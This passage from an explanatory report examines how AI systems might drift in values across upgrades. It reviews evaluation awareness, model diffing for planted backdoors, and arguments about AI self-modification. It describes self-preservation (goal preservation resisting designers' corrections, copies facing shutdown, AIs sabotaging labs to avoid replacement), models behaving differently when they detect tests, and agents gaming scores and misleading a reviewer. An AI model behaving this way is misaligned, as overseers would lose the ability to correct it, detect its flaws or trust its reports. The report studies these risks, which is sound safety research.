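A less-informed copy may also object to what the system now wants because a short, accurate summary of it convinces the copy that the system has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having other AIs look for such summaries. This could catch a system that had reasoned its way to something terrible through a long chain of plausible steps. But accurate summaries can also make good decisions sound terrible. A doctor from 1700 who heard that modern doctors deliberately inject healthy babies with weakened viruses might conclude that murderers had taken over medicine. The doctor would need to ask questions before judging, and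 *AGI and Lock-in* similarly proposes letting less-informed copies question the system about its reasoning.

The remaining reason is that the verdict depends on something the system itself regards as irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. But the original may have had the same inconsistency, and this sign does not reveal drift that all the copies share.

These signs therefore work best for firm rules, such as never deceiving a patient, and less well for values that require weighing one thing against another. If the judges can't agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic and stop its systems from seeing whatever caused the dispute. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could go further and halt progress in philosophy, or even in technology, though it might then keep flawed values because it never discovered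 the flaws.

### Testing stronger systems in small steps

Briefing the original doesn't help if it isn't capable enough to follow its successor's reasons. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes making each new system only slightly more capable than the individual testers, and using several testers, with more processing power, to check each of its decisions. It presents this as a hope. A group of weaker chess players may not understand a grandmaster's plan, however long they discuss it, but they could check a long proof one line at a time. The method therefore works only for decisions that testers can divide into parts they understand.

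Trusting only the original also makes upgrades slower and more expensive. Suppose ten systems can reliably check one that is a step above them. Checking a system three steps above the original then takes ten systems from the second step, a hundred from the first and a thousand originals. An institution could instead trust each version once it passes, and need only ten testers at each step, but then a mistake at one step affects all the later ones. Fifty upgrades in a row could each pass 3,000 tests, bounding the disagreement rate at 0.1% per upgrade, and still allow a total disagreement rate of about 5%. Testing the latest version directly against the first would reveal this accumulated disagreement, at least in cases that the first version can understand.

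Testers could guard against slanted explanations by asking one copy of the stronger system to argue for its decision and another to argue against it, giving each equal time. If the original can be persuaded of either conclusion, its approval is poor evidence that the stronger system has kept the original's values.

The testers can also drift, because they see some of the same information as the system they are testing. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that a few unaffected testers would be enough to alert the institution, which could then reset everyone involved. This works if the institution listens to the minority. The paper also suggests starting with tests that need few resources and using more demanding ones only when there is some reason for suspicion.

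AI companies already use simpler gates. OpenAI says it introduced an alignment evaluation that must be completed before any internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. A gate like this limits the harm a bad upgrade can do while people are still examining it.

### Situations that testers can't produce

Testers can't simulate ten years of work before each upgrade. They also can't produce some inputs that an AI would easily recognise. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of factoring a large number that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes may be practically impossible, but anyone who has them can multiply them to check. Suppose a system behaves well unless its context contains the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. The system would pass every test its testers could create, but would misbehave if someone later found the factors and entered them.

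An ordinary system probably wouldn't learn such a strange rule by accident. But a system that wanted to deceive its testers could look for a sign that nobody could have faked, such as news of a real event that took years to unfold. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising a system whenever it meets something that testers clearly couldn't have prepared for. A person or another system would have to recognise these situations, which may be new to the supervisors too.

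### Systems that recognise tests

A system may also behave differently simply because it can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *AGI and Lock-in* expected testers to be at least as capable as the systems they tested, so that they would notice anything that gave a test away. That condition is hard to meet with the strongest models of 2026.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six open-weight models it studied, a simple classifier could use the model's activations to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier would rank the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes earlier work in which models were asked to make the same distinction between transcripts. The best models scored up to 83% on the same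 measure, and up to 95% on transcripts of agents at work.

Models also mention tests without being asked. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models, even though it was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 often recognised tests or reasoned about being graded, and didn't always say so. *EvalDetectBench* therefore treats what models say as a lower bound on what they recognise. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time.

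OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer reports that Astra also mentioned being tested much more often than Sol did, so the lower rate may not mean that Astra is better aligned. Apollo Research, which tested Astra independently, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment."

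Suppose, for example, that two models would each misbehave in 1% of real tasks but never when they recognise a test. If the old model recognises 20% of tests and the new one 60%, testers will measure misbehaviour rates of 0.8% for the old model and 0.4% for the new one. The measured rate halves even though both models would misbehave equally often in real use. Nobody has shown that this explains Astra's result, but OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits what its evaluations show.

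It is less clear how much recognising a test usually changes a model's behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that stating that something is a test has only a limited effect on behaviour. It also cites a comparison of 25 models in which the "compliance gap" between observed and unobserved conditions exceeded 1% for only five. Recognition may therefore have a large effect on only a few models.

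Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, used records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check whether models could tell its tests from real work. It warns that testers may be unable to keep models from recognizing some tests, because developers probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks involved. For example, a model that suddenly gets the chance to sabotage an AI laboratory has good reason to suspect a test.

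Another check is to compare how often a model mentions tests during evaluations and in real conversations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates for Beam, except in a test of jailbreaks. It adds that a model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of one. Both a frozen original and its successor may answer differently when they suspect they are being tested.

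### Comparing the internals

Comparing two models' internals might reveal changes that don't show in their answers. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed. It is appealing because researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. Some versions compare only the models' output probabilities.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had given odd beliefs or habits, such as loving cats or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on the first few words of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the differences in their activations. They translated these differences into words, and also added the differences to the changed model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned.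 The cat-loving model produced words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", though the web texts were unrelated to cats.

An AI investigator given these results and allowed to ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models with planted changes. An investigator with 50 questions and no access to the internals did so for 39%. But the planted changes were unusually easy to find because the training data was narrow. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigators mostly failed. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no trace, so the method is weakest on the broad training that developers use to upgrade a model.

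In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) had more success with mixed data by comparing the scores that two models give to every possible next token. They tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders prefer, and then to hide them. "Chocolate" was among the words whose scores rose most often, and one of the beliefs was that graders like chocolate in recipes, even where it is inappropriate. The comparison found words related to at least a third of the beliefs.

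Many of the beliefs left no obvious clue, and someone still has to work out what a clue such as "chocolate" means. The results also depended on the text the models read. Spanish text brought up words for colours, which pointed to a belief about answers in Spanish. Testers don't have to name the change they are looking for, but they can still miss it by choosing the wrong texts, just as they can with ordinary tests.

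Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on five planted backdoors. One backdoor made a model bring up whales after a secret phrase, and another made it criticise Elon Musk whenever he was the subject. The best method compared the two models' weights and translated the differences into words. Its top ten words included one that pointed to the backdoor in 11 of 12 experiments, some of them on versions trained to hide their backdoors. But each kind of comparison missed backdoors that were hidden in certain ways.

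The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the secret phrases, but always with normal answers. For a model that complied with harmful requests after a secret word, the comparison brought up words connected with refusing. In one version of the experiment, it also brought up such words for the control, which always refused, so this was a false alarm. The comparison showed that training had affected refusals, but not that a secret word switched them off. All the models had 4 billion weights, and between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor, so a smaller change hidden in a large upgrade might be much harder to find.

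*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes that a feature that appears when a changed model reads new text may come from the text instead of the training. Researchers therefore also run the old model on the new text and the new model on the old text. Only features that appear when both the model and the text are new are likely to come from the training.

A replacement model with a different design is harder to compare, because its activations don't correspond to the original's. A crosscoder learns a common set of features for two models. Earlier crosscoders worked poorly on narrow changes, but Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, isolated the features responsible for such changes in ten models where they had been planted. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some features for each model and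 compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. They found a feature in Qwen for agreeing with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening each feature made that model's answers more partisan in the expected direction.

These differences look more like values than a fondness for whales does, and nobody had planted them or set the tool to look for politics. But nobody has a complete list of the real differences between Llama and Qwen, so nobody can say how many the crosscoder missed. In an artificial example where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew the true differences, their method found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it generally raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade for safety work, where missing a dangerous change is worse than investigating a harmless one.

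Comparing the two systems' answers may work as well as comparing their internal features in many cases. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model describing differences in two models' behaviour did about as well as a method based on internal features. Its descriptions were usually more abstract, which might make them easier for a frozen original to judge. For example, the original could object to the statement "The new version is more willing to override a patient's wishes", but it probably couldn't interpret a list of altered features.

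## Whether an AI that wants to keep its values would modify itself

A hospital that upgrades its AI can keep the old version and ask it to judge the new one. An AI making the decision itself could pursue its goals by running additional exact copies of itself, which would keep its values, or by building a more capable system, which might not. Salib notes that talk of an AI's fears and wishes can be metaphorical here, because the argument holds as long as the AI acts as if it had them.

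### When an upgrade is worth the risk

Let *C* be the value of what exact copies would achieve, *S* the value of an upgrade that keeps the AI's values, and *F* the value of one that loses them, all judged by the AI's current values. If *p* is the chance that the upgrade keeps them, it beats copying on average when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*, or *p* > (*C* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*).

If copying alone is worth 100, a successful upgrade 150 and a failed one 0, upgrading has a higher expected value than copying only if the probability of success, *p*, is above two thirds. Other circumstances change the threshold.

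| Situation | Copies | Successful upgrade | Failed upgrade | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 100 | 150 | 0 | 67% |
| A failed successor does harm | 100 | 150 | −50 | 75% |
| A failed successor keeps some of the values | 100 | 150 | 60 | 44% |
| A rival will soon outcompete the copies | 40 | 150 | 0 | 27% |
| The copies face shutdown next month | 15 | 150 | 0 | 10% |

Rivals and deadlines lower the threshold only if the upgraded AI would handle them better than the copies would. If the rival also cut the value of a successful upgrade by 60%, from 150 to 60, the threshold would be 40/60, or two thirds again.

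The threshold also falls if the AI can test its successor before releasing it and go back to using copies if the successor fails. In the basic case, it falls from 67% to 50% if the tests catch half of all failures, and to 17% if they catch 90%. These figures ignore the time and resources testing takes and the good successors that the tests would reject by mistake.

### Omohundro's argument for protecting goals

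Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning them, it would spend its future working against what it now cares about. An agent that can foresee this has good reason to refuse. He expects such systems to want to improve themselves, because a better algorithm would benefit them for the rest of their existence, but he expects them to study themselves in detail first.

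He doubted that designers could prevent a system from modifying itself. If they made it averse to changing its own code, it could build another agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software and change that instead. His argument assumes that self-improvement serves the system's goals, and under the decision rule, that depends on the numbers.

Omohundro's argument also assumes that the system has consistent goals to protect. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to remove such inconsistencies until they behave as if they were maximising a utility function. But to become consistent, the traveller has to give up one of the three preferences, and the preferences themselves don't determine which. A system might therefore have to change its values before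 it had a utility function to protect.

Omohundro describes three exceptions in which even a system with a utility function would change that function. Two of them involve an odd function that refers to itself, such as one that assigns value to the stored function being zero, and a function that takes up so much storage that the system deletes parts it never expects to use.

The third exception, which he credits to Shulman, is more realistic. Suppose a rival can steal 50 units from an AI, and the AI would lose another 10 by retaliating. Retaliating after the theft would only add to its losses, so its threat to retaliate isn't credible. If the AI makes itself value revenge and shows the rival this change, the rival may leave it alone. The AI has then changed its values because doing so served its old ones. This would be hard for neural networks at present, because the AI would have to install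 the new value precisely and the rival would have to be able to verify it.

### Which agents would preserve their goals

Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds for only some kinds of agent. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will use next. Choosing the same function again leaves the agent unmodified.

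A *realistic* agent predicts how its modified self would act, and judges the results by its current utility function *u*ₜ. It picks the action with the highest value of

E[ Σ γ^(*k*−*t*) *u*ₜ(history up to step *k*) ],

where the sum runs over every step *k* from the present step *t* onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. An *ignorant* agent also uses *u*ₜ, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.

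Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a command instead of a move to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose it currently earns 0.5 per step on average, it would earn nothing at chess after the change, and γ is 0.9. For simplicity, suppose it can still make a normal move on the step when it makes the change.

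| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent doesn't want to ruin its chess, but it might do so by accident because it sees no difference between the options. The agent that retrained its own model in Irregular's experiment somewhat resembles the ignorant agent.

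Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy according to its utility function, it may still rewrite itself, but every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions by that original function. The proof covers only the situations the agent actually reaches. It also doesn't rule out tampering. For example, an agent that plays chess could change the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

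Goal preservation can be bad for the agent's designers. If they made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they wanted the agent to learn its values gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning, because it judges the future by its present values.

The model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. Everitt and colleagues name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. It matters a great deal for neural networks, because an AI that can change itself only by running a training procedure can't choose its next utility function directly and learns the result afterwards. Even a realistic agent then has just an estimate of *p*, and may risk a modification that changes its values.

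### Salib's argument that most AIs would wait

Salib thinks most AIs that could improve themselves would have good reason not to. The standard argument for fearing AIs more capable than humans is that they can have almost any goal, that most goals give them reasons to seek resources and protect themselves, and that nobody knows how to give them the right goals. Salib argues that the same reasoning applies equally to an AI considering whether to build a better one. For example, an AI that makes paper clips might create a more powerful system to collect steel, and that system might then dismantle the hardware the first AI runs on.

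The AI wouldn't avoid the danger by retraining its own weights. Its decision depends on which goals the resulting system will pursue, whether or not philosophers would count that system as the same AI. It also can't rely on giving its successor the same reward formula, as the case of the metal-bender and the metal-caster showed.

An AI's decision about whether to modify itself depends on three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved system with its present goals. Salib considers the six orders in which an AI could develop these abilities, and how dangerous each order would be for humans.

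| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order were likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses until it can align | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| 2. Improve, align, see risk | Improves without ever pausing | High | Low |
| 3. See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low | Low |
| 4. See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low | Low |
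| 5. Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| 6. Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely because it goes from the easiest ability to the hardest. To see the risk, an AI needs to understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, he argues, because there are many ways to build a capable AI and only a few of them produce an aligned one. Human abilities follow the same pattern. Almost anyone can understand the risk well enough to follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, few people can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

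The last column of the table depends on what else would be true if a given order were likely. In orders 4, 5 and 6, AIs learn to align successors before they learn to improve themselves. If that were likely, alignment would have to be easier than improving AI, which humans can already do, so humans should solve alignment soon too. In orders 2, 5 and 6, alignment comes before any understanding of the risk, so it would have to happen without anyone aiming at it. Salib suggests this might happen because capable systems naturally discover moral truths, which would be good news if those truths matched human values. He admits systems might instead align themselves to whoever built them, but finds it hard to think of a mechanism for this.

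These reassurances are weaker than the argument for the third order. An AI that has solved alignment can make its successors share its own goals, which may be terrible for humans. Humans are safe only if they find a solution first, and an AI might have methods they lack, such as experimenting on thousands of exact copies of itself.

If the third order is right, Salib predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". In the basic example, an AI with a 60% chance of keeping its values would expect 90 from an upgrade, so it would prefer the 100 from copies. If another year of research would raise the chance to 90%, the expected value of the upgrade would rise to 135, and waiting could be better than copying or upgrading immediately. Humans would also have that year to try to solve alignment.

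Even if each AI wanted to wait, competition might push them all to improve themselves. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate more easily than people because there might be only a handful of them, exact copies might predict each other's choices, and they might be able to show each other their code. They could also act against human developers by corrupting data or adding bugs that lead research to dead ends. They would have an extra motive to do this because developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. So even if Salib's argument is right, the world could still be unsafe because AIs might secretly sabotage laboratories.

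### Objections to Salib's argument

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short post, argues for a stronger version of the thesis, that an agent shouldn't improve itself unless it can guarantee that the result will share its goals. But the decision rule doesn't require a guarantee. A 70% chance that the result will share its goals is enough in the basic case, and an AI about to be shut down might accept 11%. The difficulty of alignment gives an AI a reason for caution, but the strength of that reason depends on its alternatives.

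Critics have also argued that caution would hold back the wrong AIs. An AI that wants only paper clips has a simple goal to pass on, while one that cares about justice, privacy and human happiness could get its successor wrong in many ways. The paper-clip AI might therefore upgrade while the humane one waited. This would be a serious problem if AIs had explicit goals that they could copy into a successor. The problem is less clear for trained networks, because a goal that is simple to describe may still be hard to find in the weights and hard to instil by training. A humane successor that got one value slightly wrong might also keep most of what the original cared about, which would make the humane AI more willing to upgrade.

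Another objection is that an AI can become much more powerful without risking its values. It could run faster, make more copies, learn more about the world or build narrow tools. These gains may be smaller than the gains from a better mind, but Salib accepts in a footnote that millions of human-level instances might together simulate superintelligence if they could coordinate freely. If 10,000 copies each worked at ten times human speed, they could do 100,000 years of human work in a year, as long as the work divided neatly. If they worked on alignment, the pause that Salib predicts might be short. I think this is the best objection to his conclusion, though it supports his view that an AI would prefer copying to retraining while it couldn't align a successor. The objection also assumes that the copies work together, which depends on whether each copy's goals refer to itself.

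An AI may also fail to notice the risk, or not mind it. An agent could follow a standard fine-tuning procedure without considering its own goals. Salib excludes agents like this from his definition of self-improvement, because he argues that anything able to improve itself deliberately must understand that it has goals. He still accepts that tools people use to improve AI are a serious danger. Even an AI that can explain the risk may not consider it when it acts. An AI that cares only about finishing its current task has no reason to mind if a later version has different goals.

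Developers currently decide which models to build. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that frontier models are already contributing to the development of their successors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are rough because Anthropic used its own models to estimate them. They measure how much of the work Claude does, not whether it wants a successor or had any choice about building one. An AI that objected would have to refuse the work or sabotage it, and its developers could then use another model.

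Finally, if fear of misaligned successors reliably stopped capable agents from building them, it should have stopped humans. Salib replies that humans are in an arms race, in which each company or country expects the others to continue. This fits the decision rule, since people who expect a rival to build a powerful AI anyway see less value in holding back. AIs would avoid such a race only if they really could cooperate better than humans. Salib acknowledges that showing each other their code might not be enough, because an AI would have to understand the other's code to learn its plans. For neural networks, that is much the same problem that makes alignment hard.

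### How reflection can change preferences

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI's values can change through the process of deciding whether to risk them. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that people have preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they were less jealous, and sometimes change as a result.

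An AI that reflected on its preferences would use the ones it currently has to decide which to keep. Suppose it has a drive to explore anything unfamiliar. Exploring is often useful, but the AI might realize it could do better by calculating when new information is worth the effort. A person might still want to remain curious, because people value curiosity for its own sake. An AI that didn't value it that way could delete the drive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that any small amount of kindness developers managed to instil might disappear in the same way.

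They also expect small differences to grow. They know people who trace their adult philosophy to a thought they had at about age six, and who doubt they would have had the same thought later that week. As an invented example, suppose an AI has two conflicting drives with strengths in the ratio 51 to 49, and each time it revises itself, the stronger drive gains enough influence to square the ratio. After seven revisions, the ratio is about 167 to 1. If an exact copy read something that tipped the balance to 49 to 51 before the first revision, the other drive would end up in control.

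Yudkowsky and Soares think a self-modifying AI would probably settle into a reflective equilibrium, in which its main preferences no longer change. Becoming more intelligent wouldn't then make it abandon a strange goal. If it made bad predictions, it would want to fix them, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. But if it wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it would keep that goal, because it would see that having the goal led to more giant cheesecakes.

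This is compatible with Omohundro's argument once the AI has reached equilibrium. Before that, "keeping its values" is ambiguous. The AI that deletes its curiosity has lost something it valued, but has followed its preferences about what to value. If the rule V from the start of this report counts both what the AI values and what it prefers to value, the two conflict, and someone has to decide which takes priority. A frozen copy of the AI might approve of the deletion, since it has the same preferences about curiosity.

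In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Salib. They say that AIs can't yet reshape themselves because they don't understand their own weights, but that AIs probably will once they can. For example, a network trained by gradient descent might work out how to build a different kind of AI that it could understand. The disagreement may be mostly about timing, because Salib also expects AIs to improve themselves once they can align the results.

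The evidence for these claims about reflection is mainly an analogy with people, and the experiments on memory described earlier are too short to test it. Asking an AI doesn't help much either. When Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT in 2025 how it would like to be different, its answer was better memory across conversations. They give this answer little weight because chatbots also say they are hungry.

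### Whether AIs can align their successors

Whether an AI that wants to keep its values would modify itself depends largely on how well it could align a successor, which researchers have begun to measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their AI agents did better than human researchers at finding methods for weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. An AI building a more capable successor would face a similar problem.

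*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and seeking power. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open-weight model. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared their scores and code. They continued for up to 48 hours or until they stopped making progress. They were not allowed to use benchmark data or have the model imitate a stronger one.

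Each score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the training had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

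For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

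The experiment closest to an AI aligning its successor used Claude Sonnet 5 to train a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, and had to improve ten behaviours together without making any significantly worse. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

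This was the same audit that Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve, so 65% may overstate how well the training would work elsewhere. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" and says it didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, as they would need to for an AI planning a series of upgrades.

Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent that wanted to pass on its own values secretly might be harder to catch.

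These results suggest that alignment arrives in parts, whereas Salib's six orders treat it as a single ability that arrives all at once. AIs can already remove some known faults from models slightly more capable than themselves, which raises *p* for values that someone can test. Chen and colleagues warn that progress may be slower on failures that appear only over days of work, so alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Faster gains in capability could make a gamble more attractive by raising the value of a successful upgrade. If that value were 1,000 instead of 150, the threshold in the basic case would fall from 67% to 10%, even if the AI had become no better at keeping its values.

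The study also started with a list of ten faults and ways to measure them. An AI that wanted to pass on all its values would have to make its own such list. If it didn't know that it loved bending metal, it would have no reason to test whether its successor did too.
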